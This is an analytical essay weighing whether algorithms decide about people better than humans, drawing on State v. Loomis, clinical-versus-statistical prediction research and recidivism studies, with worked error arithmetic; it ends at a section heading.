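# Do algorithms decide better than people? The Awful Human and Better Together arguments

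## The two arguments and what a better decision would be

Courts, employers, lenders and schools now use algorithms in many of their decisions about people. In this debate, an algorithm is any fixed procedure, run by computer or by hand, that turns recorded information into a score, a recommendation or a decision. The term covers both a points table that a clerk fills in and a language model. Sometimes the output is the final decision, and sometimes it goes to a judge, a caseworker or a recruiter, who then decides.

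People commonly use two arguments to justify having algorithms make or aid decisions. The Awful Human Argument is that people decide so badly that machines should replace them or would do better. The Better Together Argument is that people aided by machines decide better than people alone. Both names come from *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024) by the legal scholars Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi, who think both arguments are "far too optimistic" when the decision is about a human being. The essay collects advocates' claims and raises objections to them from law, philosophy and other people's experiments, but offers no data of its own.

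### The Awful Human Argument

Critics often fault human decision-makers for drawing on a narrow range of experience, working slowly, acting on impulse, and relying on mental shortcuts that mislead them. Machines are supposed to be faster and more consistent. Solove and Matsumi quote Cary Coglianese and Lavi Ben Dor's claim that machine-learning predictions "often outperform humans in executing important tasks". The quoted article, *AI in Adjudication and Administration* (2021), mostly surveys the digital tools in American courts and agencies. It found no fully automated decisions in either, and it says the tools show promise if governments manage them responsibly.

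In *Governing by Algorithm* (2022), the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein explains human error as a combination of bias, which leans in one direction on average, and noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Suppose that 30 in 100 defendants with a certain record go on to miss a court date, and that three judges who read the same file put the chance at 30, 40 and 50 per cent. Their average is 40, so as a group they have a bias of 10 points, and the spread around 40 is noise. The squared errors are 0, 100 and 400, which average about 167. Bias accounts for 100 of that (ten squared) and noise for 67 (the variance of the three estimates). For any set of judgements of one case, mean squared error equals squared bias plus variance.

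A formula that returned 40 for every such file would keep all of the bias but remove the noise, reducing the mean squared error to 100. Its bias could even rise from 10 points to about 13 before its mean squared error matched the judges'. This is the arithmetic behind Sunstein's claim that algorithms reduce errors by eliminating noise. But it depends on squaring the errors, which gives large ones disproportionate weight. Without squaring, the judges and the formula both miss by 10 points on average.

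Sunstein adds that algorithms don't use mental shortcuts, so they can counteract cognitive biases. He concedes that they can encode discrimination through their inputs or the outcomes their designers choose to predict.

As premises and conclusion, the argument runs:

1. People who make a certain kind of decision make many errors, through bias and noise.
2. An algorithm does not tire, take shortcuts or give two answers to the same file.
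3. So an algorithm would make the decision better, and should take it over.

The conclusion does not yet follow, because the premises leave out errors that machines make and people avoid. A judge may see something in the courtroom that no database holds. The outcome in the training data may also be only a proxy for the one that matters. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel's *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform* (2018) gives the example of a tool that predicts drug arrests when the court cares about drug crimes. Where police arrest black people more often than white people for the same offence, that tool will overestimate the risk that black defendants pose. To show that a machine errs less than people do, someone has to compare the two on the same cases by the same measure.

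The better advocates accept this. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) ask "what will work better: human algorithms or digital ones". By human algorithms they mean the brain and the procedures of legislatures, courts and agencies. They want officials to decide case by case, after checking whether the task meets the preconditions for machine learning. Sunstein similarly holds that algorithms are especially useful where the human is more likely to err and the algorithm less likely, according to the summary in The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023). In this form, the argument needs separate evidence for each kind of decision. It also needs a premise about value, because fewer errors justify replacing the human only if nothing else of comparable worth is lost.

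### The Better Together Argument and State v. Loomis

The second argument, Better Together, is more modest, so it tends to meet less resistance. A person still makes the decision and the algorithm contributes information, on the premise that more information is better than less. Solove and Matsumi find that premise in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin criminal case.

Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The presentence report included an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares a defendant's criminal file and interview answers with data on a similar group. A risk score is an algorithm's estimate of how likely a person is to do something. COMPAS gives three, each from one to ten, for pretrial, general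 and violent reoffending, and Loomis scored high on all of them. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision, and imposed consecutive sentences that included six years of confinement.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process because the company kept the weighting of the factors secret, the scores described a group and not him, and they took account of gender. The state's supreme court rejected all three grounds. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* that COMPAS "has the potential to provide sentencing courts with more complete information", and that a score considered along with other factors helps a judge reach an individualised sentence.

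The court was more guarded than Solove and Matsumi's account, which reports it as holding that the algorithm was merely providing "more complete information". Bradley barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating them as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry written cautions that the weighting is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing. (In a later experiment, which Solove and Matsumi cite,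 these cautions had no significant effect on participants' decisions.) Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added in a concurrence that a court may consider a score but may not rely on it.

The case is very weak evidence that judges decide better with a score. The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and Bradley found that he had given the score "little or no weight", so it cannot have improved his decision. The ruling establishes that judges may look at a score, but the justices had no evidence on whether doing so leads to better sentences. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court had got few answers even about how COMPAS works.

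The argument, then, has this form:

1. The algorithm's output adds information to what the person already has.
2. People decide better with more information than with less.
3. So a person with the output decides better than the same person without it.

Premise 1 can fail. COMPAS scores, for example, draw largely on criminal history, which the judge has already read, so much of what they add is a particular way of weighting that history. Premise 2 is true of an ideal reasoner, who gives every fact its due weight and so can never expect to decide worse by seeing more information. For real people, it needs the further assumption that they follow the machine where it is more likely to be right and override it where they have relevant information it lacks.

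Many advocates hope for a successful combination of this kind. Lobel (2022), in *The equality machine*, argues at book length that digital technology can be a force for equality. Lemley, in *Discrimination and the Human Algorithm*, quotes her test for the technology, which is that we need only be convinced of its "ability to do better than our current systems". Solove and Matsumi place her among the optimists about integration. That is only half right, since in *Reply to the Dream Team* she calls it simply erroneous to treat the insertion of a human as a cure for every risk of AI. She would also compare people and machines over time, asking how easily someone can detect the flaws of each and how far each can improve.

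In a 2017 newspaper article quoted in the essay, Corbett-Davies, Goel and Sandra González-Bailón argue that badly designed algorithms can worsen historical inequalities, while well-designed ones can reduce the problems of unaided human decisions. In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel wrote that risk assessments are "at least in theory" better than judges at identifying defendants who pose a danger or will fail to appear in court, but warned that judges may not follow the scores they receive.

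*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024), a meta-analysis of experiments, separates two standards for judging whether humans and machines are better together. Augmentation means that the human with the machine does better than the human alone. Synergy means that the pair does better than either alone. The Better Together Argument is a claim about augmentation only, which is a low standard. A mediocre judge who copied an excellent formula nine times in ten would probably meet it, even if every departure from the formula were a mistake. On average, the combinations achieve augmentation but not synergy, according to *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update of that meta-analysis.

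The two arguments therefore conflict as much as they support each other. If the machine alone does better than the pair, a finding of augmentation doesn't justify keeping the person on grounds of accuracy, and it may be a reason to remove them. Anyone who wants to keep a person for the sake of accuracy has to show synergy. If the aim is something else, such as accountability, they have to say how many extra errors it is worth.

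### The objections

Solove and Matsumi limit their case to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on individuals, a line they take from the European Union's data protection law. They generally leave aside uses such as manufacturing, agriculture and self-driving cars, except where those involve a moral choice that affects people. Within that limit they object that:

- Machines decide in a fundamentally different way from people, so that comparing the two is comparing apples with oranges.
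- Algorithms favour what designers can quantify, and qualitative facts about a person's life drop out.
- Machines have neither emotion nor moral understanding, and decisions about people's welfare need both.
- The goals of such decisions conflict, and some decisions, such as the length of a sentence, have no correct answer against which to measure accuracy.
- Nobody can verify a prediction of reoffending when it is made, and acting on it alters the future it describes.
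- Bias persists because the data come from a biased society, and an algorithm can repeat it at a scale and with a consistency that people cannot match.
- People review algorithmic output badly: they defer to it, overlook its errors, and depart from it in ways that make the result less accurate.
- Algorithms offer consistency and people offer discretion, and policymakers who want both rarely explain how to reconcile them.
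- Officials who depart from a score can expect suspicion and demands for justification, which pushes them to accept it.
- Tools that are supposed to assist people can become instruments of surveillance, as some monitoring systems for truck drivers have.
- Attention to whether a tool predicts well draws attention away from faults in the decision itself, such as how much the risk of reoffending should count in a sentence.

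The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey go further in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, a conversation with Hendrix (2026), and argue that AI systems erode the institutions that make such decisions.

Not all of these objections help the essay's case. Evidence that people handle a machine's output badly counts heavily against the Better Together Argument, but it is also evidence of human error, and a reader could conclude from it that the human reviewer should be removed. Solove and Matsumi counter that conclusion only with their separate objections to machines deciding alone. The apples-and-oranges objection, taken literally, would also rule out their own claim that machines might make decisions worse. A court has to choose some arrangement of people and machines, and under each one the defendant goes either to jail or home, so the outcomes can be compared.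 The objection still supports a narrower point, that two arrangements can differ in ways that no count of errors would show.

Solove and Matsumi's argument that inconsistent bias does less harm than consistent bias is stronger than it first looks. In the example of the three judges, a defendant who drew the most accurate judge got an exactly correct risk estimate. Under the formula nobody does, though a defendant who would have drawn the harshest judge is better off. Whether everyone should face the same error, or errors that depend on which judge they draw, is a question about fairness. Comparing squared errors settles it only if we assume that one large error is worse than several small ones.

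### Predictions, decisions and the price of an error

A risk score is a prediction of what will happen, not a decision about what to do. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that even a perfect forecast of who will miss a court date would not show that the court should demand money bail, because a text reminder or a transport voucher might serve everyone better. Sentencing is even further removed from prediction. Bradley cites four purposes for it (deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation) and calls a risk tool "a poor fit" for setting a sentence's length or severity.

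When a decision does depend on a prediction, it can go wrong in two ways. The court can detain someone who would not have reoffended (a false alarm) or release someone who does reoffend (a miss). Suppose a court has 100 defendants, of whom 20 would reoffend if released. The table compares the judge alone, the formula alone, and the judge with the formula's advice against the crude policy of releasing everyone. The figures are invented, and they assume we know what detained people would have done if released, which no court knows.

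| Arrangement | Detained | Reoffenders caught | Misses | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 30 | 12 | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Formula alone | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Judge with formula | 26 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Release everyone | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The formula makes fewer errors than the judge, 20 against 26, but releasing everyone would also produce 20. Comparing totals isn't enough, because the two kinds of error may not be equally bad and need to be weighted. Let a miss be *w* times as bad as a false alarm. The judge's weighted total is then 8*w* + 18 and the formula's is 10*w* + 10, and the two are equal when *w* is 4. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the formula does better, with 40 against the judge's 42. If it is five times as bad, the judge does better, with 58 against the formula's 60. When *w* is below 1, releasing everyone is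 better than using either.

The value of *w* expresses how a society weighs jailing a harmless person against releasing someone who commits a crime. People disagree about that, and no amount of data on defendants can determine it. To this extent, Solove and Matsumi are right that accuracy cannot settle what a good decision is.

Even a court that puts *w* above 4 may do better with the formula than with the judge. The judge detains 30 people and the formula 20, so part of the difference between their results comes from severity rather than skill. A fair comparison of skill would have both detain the same number. The court could lower the formula's cut-off to detain the next ten people on its list as well. If two of those ten would have reoffended, the formula would match the judge exactly, with 12 caught and 18 false alarms. If three would have, it would do better than the judge whatever the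 value of *w*. Ten people picked at random from the 80 whom the formula released would include 1.25 reoffenders on average, so the formula's ranking at that point in the list would need to be only modestly better than chance to match the judge.

The weight given to a miss relative to a false alarm, *w*, also affects the verdict on the pair. With the formula's advice, the judge catches the same 12 reoffenders as before and detains four fewer harmless people, which is augmentation whatever the value of *w*. But there is synergy only when *w* is above 2, because the pair's weighted errors total 8*w* + 14 and the formula's total 10*w* + 10. On the same 100 cases, someone who thinks a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm would find synergy, while an experimenter who counts all errors equally (*w* = 1) would report that adding the judge made the formula's decisions worse.

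## Experts and formulas compared on the same cases

The most direct way to test whether machines predict better than people is to have an expert and a formula use the same files to predict what each person will do, then check which predictions came closer to what happened. Psychologists and sociologists have run such tests since the 1920s, mostly with formulas simple enough to work out by hand.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the question its standard form in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He distinguished between gathering facts and combining them, and the comparison between experts and formulas is about how well each combines them. In mechanical prediction, an explicit formula combines the facts, whoever gathered them, so a psychiatrist's impression of a patient can be one of the inputs. In clinical (or holistic) prediction, a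 person combines the facts in their head.

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl describe the earliest comparison they knew of, from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois parolees were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable fraction of cases undecided.

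In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared how well college counsellors and an equation predicted freshmen's marks. The equation used only school grades and an aptitude test score. The counsellors had both of these, plus an interview, personality and interest scores, and an eight-page form about things like hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men. By 1954 Meehl had collected about 20 such studies, and according to Grove and Meehl, the formula was at least as accurate as the experts in every one.

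### The size of the advantage

Forty years later Grove led a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 136 studies comparing clinicians with formulas in health and human behaviour, from psychiatric diagnosis to parole violation. In each study, both had to predict for the same people, and the clinician had to have all the information the formula used. In most of the studies the clinician had more. Grove and Meehl counted a study for one side if its lead was at least as large as the gap between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By that rule, 64 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinician, and 64 were roughly level.

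In the full report, published in 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of studies and clearly less accurate in 6 to 16 per cent.

Clinicians' training and experience made little difference to how well they did against the formula. The eight studies that clinicians won had no subject or profession in common, and Grove and Meehl attribute those wins to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. The second explanation supports relying on clinicians more than Grove and Meehl seem to recognize. A psychiatrist who wins by knowing more than the formula hasn't shown any skill at combining facts, but if psychiatrists usually know more, that is a good reason to let them decide. Grove and Meehl also suggest crediting ties to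 the formula, since it is generally cheaper. This matters a good deal because about half of the studies were ties, and it assumes that the clinician provides nothing else worth paying for.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only mental health practitioners. Across 67 studies over 56 years, it found statistical methods somewhat more accurate than practitioners overall, and 13 per cent more accurate in the most stringent group of studies. The margin varied with the type of prediction, the formula, and how much information the practitioners and the formula each had. The two reviews cover overlapping fields and decades, so they probably share many studies, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than agreement between independent reviews would be.

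*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and admissions. The experts knew the jobs and organisations involved, and many had more information about the applicants than the formula did. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and later results, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

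| Outcome predicted | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Kuncel and colleagues describe the gap for job performance as an improvement of more than 50 per cent, which is right for the correlation. The improvement looks smaller when the task is to choose between two applicants. If scores and performance follow the usual bell curves, a correlation of 0.28 means picking the better applicant about 59 times in 100, and 0.44 means doing so 64 or 65 times. The difference is useful to an employer who hires thousands, but either method would often be wrong about any one applicant.

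Some of the formulas' lead may also come from overfitting. When researchers choose a formula's weights to suit one group and test it on the same group, the weights partly reflect chance patterns in that group. One of the 25 samples had 35 employees and at least six kinds of measure, and the formula's correlation with job performance was 0.78 against the assessors' 0.35. Kuncel and colleagues adjusted for overfitting. Under their strictest adjustment, which estimates how well the weights would work on new applicants, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not beat it on any. In the unadjusted figures, the formula was ahead in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a study of 38 students in which faculty ratings did much better than the formula, 0.74 against 0.54.

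### Noise and the unpredictable

One reason that formulas do better is noise. The squared-error arithmetic used for the three judges needs one more term when the aim is to predict what a particular person will actually do:

mean squared error = bias² + noise² + the part that no one can predict

Here noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Without the last term, a judge with a bias of 3 and noise of 4 scores 9 + 16 = 25, and a formula with the same bias and no noise scores 9, which is almost two-thirds lower. If illnesses, lucky breaks and other things that can't be predicted from the file add 100 to both, the scores become 125 and 109, and the formula's advantage is only about an eighth. So experts can be very noisy and still lose by the modest margins in the meta-analyses.

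*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes the noise audit, which measures the problem by having an organisation's staff judge the same cases independently. At an insurance company, underwriters set premiums for the same five invented customers. The typical difference between two underwriters was 55 per cent, as when one sets a premium of 725 dollars and the other 1,275. That was about five times what most of the underwriters and their executives had expected. The book also reports a study in which 208 criminal judges read 16 invented cases. In one case, the average recommended prison term was 1.1 years, but one judge recommended 15 years.

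An auditor can measure noise without knowing the right answer, which makes the method easy to use but also means it cannot detect a bias that everyone shares. An organisation with noisy staff doesn't necessarily need a formula, because it could average several people's judgments instead. If four independent judges each have a bias of 3 and noise of 4, averaging their answers cuts the squared noise from 16 to 4 and the total squared error from 25 to 13. A formula would cut the total to 9, so averaging achieves most of the same reduction, but it takes four times the labour of using one judge.

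### A model of the judge, and equal weights

Researchers can also remove the noise from a single judge's predictions. They record the judge's predictions on many cases, fit a formula that reproduces them as closely as possible, and use the formula in the judge's place. The formula is based only on the judge's predictions, not on the outcomes, yet it usually predicts the outcomes better than the judge does. Dawes (1979) reviews the evidence in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. For example, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinical psychologists to tell psychosis from neurosis using the results of a personality questionnaire, and for 26 of them, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist.

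Dawes knew of one published exception, a 1976 study in which Robert Libby had bank loan officers predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers got 74 per cent right and models of their judgments got 72 per cent. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72 per cent of the models were now more accurate than the officers they were based on. Because he did this after seeing Libby's result, the case is probably best left undecided.

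The lens model, a framework that the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s, explains how a copy can beat the original. In its standard equation, a judge's accuracy (the correlation between predictions and outcomes) is

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is the accuracy of the best formula, which is a weighted sum of the facts. G is how closely the judge's usual way of weighting the facts agrees with the best one, and Rₛ is how consistently the judge sticks to it. C measures the judge's insight beyond the formula, which is how closely their departures from their usual weighting match the best formula's errors. The accuracy of the model of the judge is G × Rₑ. If C is zero, the judge's own accuracy is G × Rₑ × Rₛ, and Rₛ is below 1 unless the judge is perfectly consistent.

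One study that Dawes reports shows the size of the two losses. Graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by their peers. The best possible weights gave a correlation of 0.69, the models of the judges averaged 0.50, and the judges themselves averaged 0.33. So, if C was zero, poor weighting lowered the judges' correlation by 0.19 and inconsistency lowered it by another 0.17. The 0.69 is somewhat inflated, because the weights were fitted to the same 90 students. For judges this inconsistent to do as well as their own models, C would have to be about 0.3. According to Kuncel and colleagues, who cite a 2008 review of lens-model studies, C is typically zero or very small.

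Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan wondered whether the judges' weights reflected any expertise. For each task they drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, keeping only the direction of each variable's effect (higher test scores still counted in a student's favour, for instance). They also tried weighting every variable equally. The table shows the correlations with the true outcomes for four tasks.

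| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

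Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, and equal weights did better still, because a weighted sum changes little when its weights change. If X and Y are unrelated measures on the same scale, for example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. Weights fitted to a small sample also reflect chance patterns in it, and Dawes says that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases for each variable before they beat equal ones.

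Grove and Meehl, by contrast, found that simple schemes such as adding up raw scores did not seem to work as well as fitted weights. This is compatible with Dawes's finding, because he first put every variable on a common scale. He points out that adding a raw test score of 680 to a grade average of 3.7 would be nonsense.

The people in these studies did contribute by choosing the variables. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died, and then rated how severe each case was overall. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the coded features predicted survival once Einhorn put them into an equation.

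Dawes's most famous formula subtracts the rate at which a couple argue from the rate at which they make love. Of 30 happily married couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, cautions that the order of the questions may matter, because a couple who have just counted their fights may revise their opinion of the marriage. In the study where the ratings came after the counting, their correlation with the formula was 0.81, compared with 0.40 in an earlier study.

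These results suggest that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. This is a narrower premise than the Awful Human Argument usually starts from.

### Untrained people against COMPAS

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) appeared to show that people with no expertise could match COMPAS, the commercial risk score in the Loomis case. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people through a website for small paid tasks and gave each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description included the defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62 per cent of the time on average, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS.

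Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism* reports that pooling the participants' answers raised their accuracy to 67 per cent, as one would expect if part of their error was noise. A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions also scored 67 per cent. COMPAS can draw on 137 features, so the study is at least as damaging to COMPAS as to the idea that algorithms outdo people. Dawes would have predicted that a formula with two well-chosen variables could do this well. No judges took part, so the study didn't measure how well judges predict.

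Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, 64 per cent for the participants and 65 for COMPAS. But they suspected that the original design had made the task unusually easy. Dressel and Farid had told participants after every answer whether they were right, whereas a judge may find out years later or never. And 48 per cent of the defendants were later rearrested, so a participant who assumed even odds would have been close to the actual rate.

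Lin and colleagues therefore varied both conditions across four experiments, with 645 participants in all. In one version, they asked about rearrest for a violent crime, which happened in 11 per cent of cases. COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time. Participants with feedback were right 83 per cent of the time, and those without it 60 per cent. They consistently overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate (how common the outcome is in the group).

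The 89 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because anyone who predicted that nobody would be rearrested for a violent crime would also have been right 89 per cent of the time, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. The participants' 60 per cent shows that their estimates were too high, but not whether they could tell a dangerous defendant from a harmless one.

A better test is to compare the rankings. In another dataset, in which 9 per cent of people returned to prison, Lin and colleagues gave participants longer descriptions that included matters such as employment and drug use, and no feedback. The half of the group that participants rated riskiest contained 58 per cent of those who returned to prison, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The figure was 74 per cent for the LSI-R, a widely used risk checklist, and 80 per cent for the researchers' own statistical model. In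 a third dataset, with a base rate of 29 per cent, the gap was much smaller, with 57 per cent for people, 62 for the checklist and 66 for the model.

When the descriptions contained only the few strongest predictors, people ranked defendants about as well as the algorithms did. Ten more facts about each defendant improved the statistical model's rankings but hardly changed the participants'. This fits what Dawes wrote about combining information, and it counts against the Better Together Argument's assumption that people decide better when they know more. Still, the participants were amateurs reading a few lines of text, and a probation officer who has met the defendant may know things that such a description leaves out.

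### The broken leg

Meehl himself described the best case for letting a person overrule the formula. Suppose a sociologist's equation gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would stick to the equation, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in its data.

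The broken leg is private information, a fact that the human can see and the algorithm cannot. The example is convincing partly because the fact is so decisive. The equation's odds are nine to one that the professor goes out, so a new fact makes staying home the better bet only if it is more than nine times as common among people who stay in as among people who go out. A broken leg easily meets that condition, but a remark that he seemed tired at lunch probably doesn't, even though it can feel like the same kind of reason to someone who knows him.

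The evidence suggests that people usually gain little from such facts. In most of the 136 studies Grove reviewed, the clinicians had more information than the formula but still seldom predicted more accurately. Sarbin's counsellors met every student and predicted no better than a formula that used two numbers. The near-zero values of C are further evidence, because they mean that when judges depart from their usual weighting, the departures are on average not much better than random.

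Dawes suggests that people think otherwise because they remember the cases that proved the formula wrong, such as the acquaintance with an unremarkable test score who went on to earn a doctorate, and forget the hunches that turned out wrong. Some hunches are also self-fulfilling. A waiter who thinks a table will tip badly may serve it less attentively and then get the small tip he expected. Dawes also recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although neither he nor Goldberg knew of a judge who had ever outperformed it.

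But averages are a poor way to detect broken legs. If a decisive fact turns up once in 200 cases, a person who used it perfectly would barely improve their overall correlation, and the researcher would report a C close to zero. The person could even do worse than the formula overall while catching every broken leg. Suppose the formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer finds five real broken legs and corrects all of them, then overrides the formula in 20 more cases on weaker grounds and is right in six. The reviewer has fixed 11 errors and introduced 14, leaving 797 cases right. The studies' results are as consistent with this as with people never noticing anything useful. The remedy depends on which is true. If people do catch broken legs but also override the formula on weaker grounds, it would make sense to keep them and restrict the grounds on which they may override it.

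### The limits of the comparison

In these comparisons, researchers fix the information in advance, in a form they can record. Dawes makes his claim about cases where the person and the formula use "the same codable input variables". People still have to choose those variables and often score them, as when an assessor rates an applicant's performance in an exercise. So even a clear win for the formula is not a reason to remove the assessor. Whether an unstructured interview produces useful facts is a separate question. The formulas in the classic studies were also much simpler than today's algorithms, and researchers have only recently begun to make the same comparison with language models.

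The researcher also needs to know the outcome, which is often known only for people who have already been selected. Dawes's figure of 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee rests on 23 students the committee had admitted. If the committee had rejected everyone it thought weak, its ratings of the admitted students would vary little, and so would predict little even if its judgement had been excellent. The same problem affects the formula's inputs, but less, because the committee didn't select on them directly. The problem is severe in studies of bail judges, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date.

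The outcome being predicted may itself be a human opinion. Several of the job performance studies use supervisors' ratings, and the Oregon formula predicted professors' opinions of students. A formula that predicts such ratings well will also reproduce any prejudice in them, which counts as accuracy in these comparisons.

Defenders of expert judgement sometimes add that circumstances change and a fixed formula goes out of date. Kuncel and colleagues reply that they know of no evidence for this in hiring, that the content of jobs such as management has been quite stable, and that weighted sums still work when their weights change a lot. This is a reasonable defence of the formula's ranking of applicants, but a weaker defence of any probability it states. The base rates in Lin's four datasets range from 9 to 48 per cent, and a tool built where half of all defendants reoffend would badly overstate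 the risk where a tenth do, even if it ranked them correctly.

These comparisons also test predictions, not decisions. In medicine, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between doctors and diagnostic rules mostly to where each sets the threshold for calling a patient ill. The better method for a given condition then depends on how harmful misses are compared with false alarms, as in the invented court.

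The contests provide less evidence about the Better Together Argument. Grove and Meehl reject the claim by some clinicians that they use both methods and so needn't choose, because whenever the two disagree about a patient, somebody has to decide which to follow or how to combine them. If C really is close to zero, the expert's opinion adds almost nothing to the best formula's prediction, so synergy is unlikely unless the expert has facts that these studies left out. Augmentation is still possible, because an expert who sees the formula's answer could improve on their own unaided judgement. To test this, researchers have to compare experts who have seen the formula's answer with experts who haven't.

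## Past decisions by judges and doctors re-analysed

Court and hospital records cover millions of decisions that judges and doctors made about real people, based on what they could see and hear at the time. Economists have used these records to estimate how the same people would have fared if an algorithm had decided instead. The judges in these studies had met the defendants, unlike most participants in the tests that used written descriptions. But the records have a large gap, because they don't show what would have happened if the judge or doctor had decided differently.

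When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back for their hearing if released. Researchers who want to assess judges' decisions can therefore see this outcome only for the defendants those judges chose to release. Economists call this the selective labels problem (in machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that an algorithm learns to predict).

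*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail decisions in New York City, is the best-known attempt to deal with the problem. It illustrates the danger with an invented case. Suppose judges know that a certain gang tattoo is a strong sign of risk and never release a young defendant who has one, but the database doesn't record tattoos. Then outcomes are known only for young defendants without the tattoo. A researcher who assumes that the jailed young defendants would have behaved like the released ones will wrongly conclude that an algorithm could safely release them all.

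### New York's riskiest defendants

The data in a 2017 working paper by Kleinberg and colleagues cover 758,027 defendants who were arrested between 2008 and 2013 and went before a judge for a bail decision. Judges released 73.6 per cent of them. Of those released, 15.2 per cent failed to appear in court, and police rearrested 25.8 per cent before their cases ended. The researchers trained an algorithm on part of the released group, using each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, and tested it on cases not used in training. The algorithm combined many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

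New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the algorithm predicted that risk. Kleinberg and colleagues use "crime" as shorthand for failure to appear, which makes their results easy to misread. Their finding that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent refers to missed court dates. The judges already had a recommendation from a local non-profit, based on a six-item checklist that included whether the defendant had a phone, a local address, and a job or a place at school.

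For the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, the algorithm put the chance of missing a court date at 62.6 per cent. Judges released 48.5 per cent of this group, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear. That was somewhat below the algorithm's forecast, but almost four times the average rate for released defendants. Police rearrested 62.7 per cent of those released from this group, including 4.8 per cent for murder, rape or robbery.

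This doesn't yet show that the judges made a mistake. The average stay in a New York jail was about two months, and a judge who considers such a stay much worse than a missed hearing could knowingly release someone who will probably not turn up. Such a judge has a low *w* in the example of the invented court with 100 defendants.

### Lenient and strict judges

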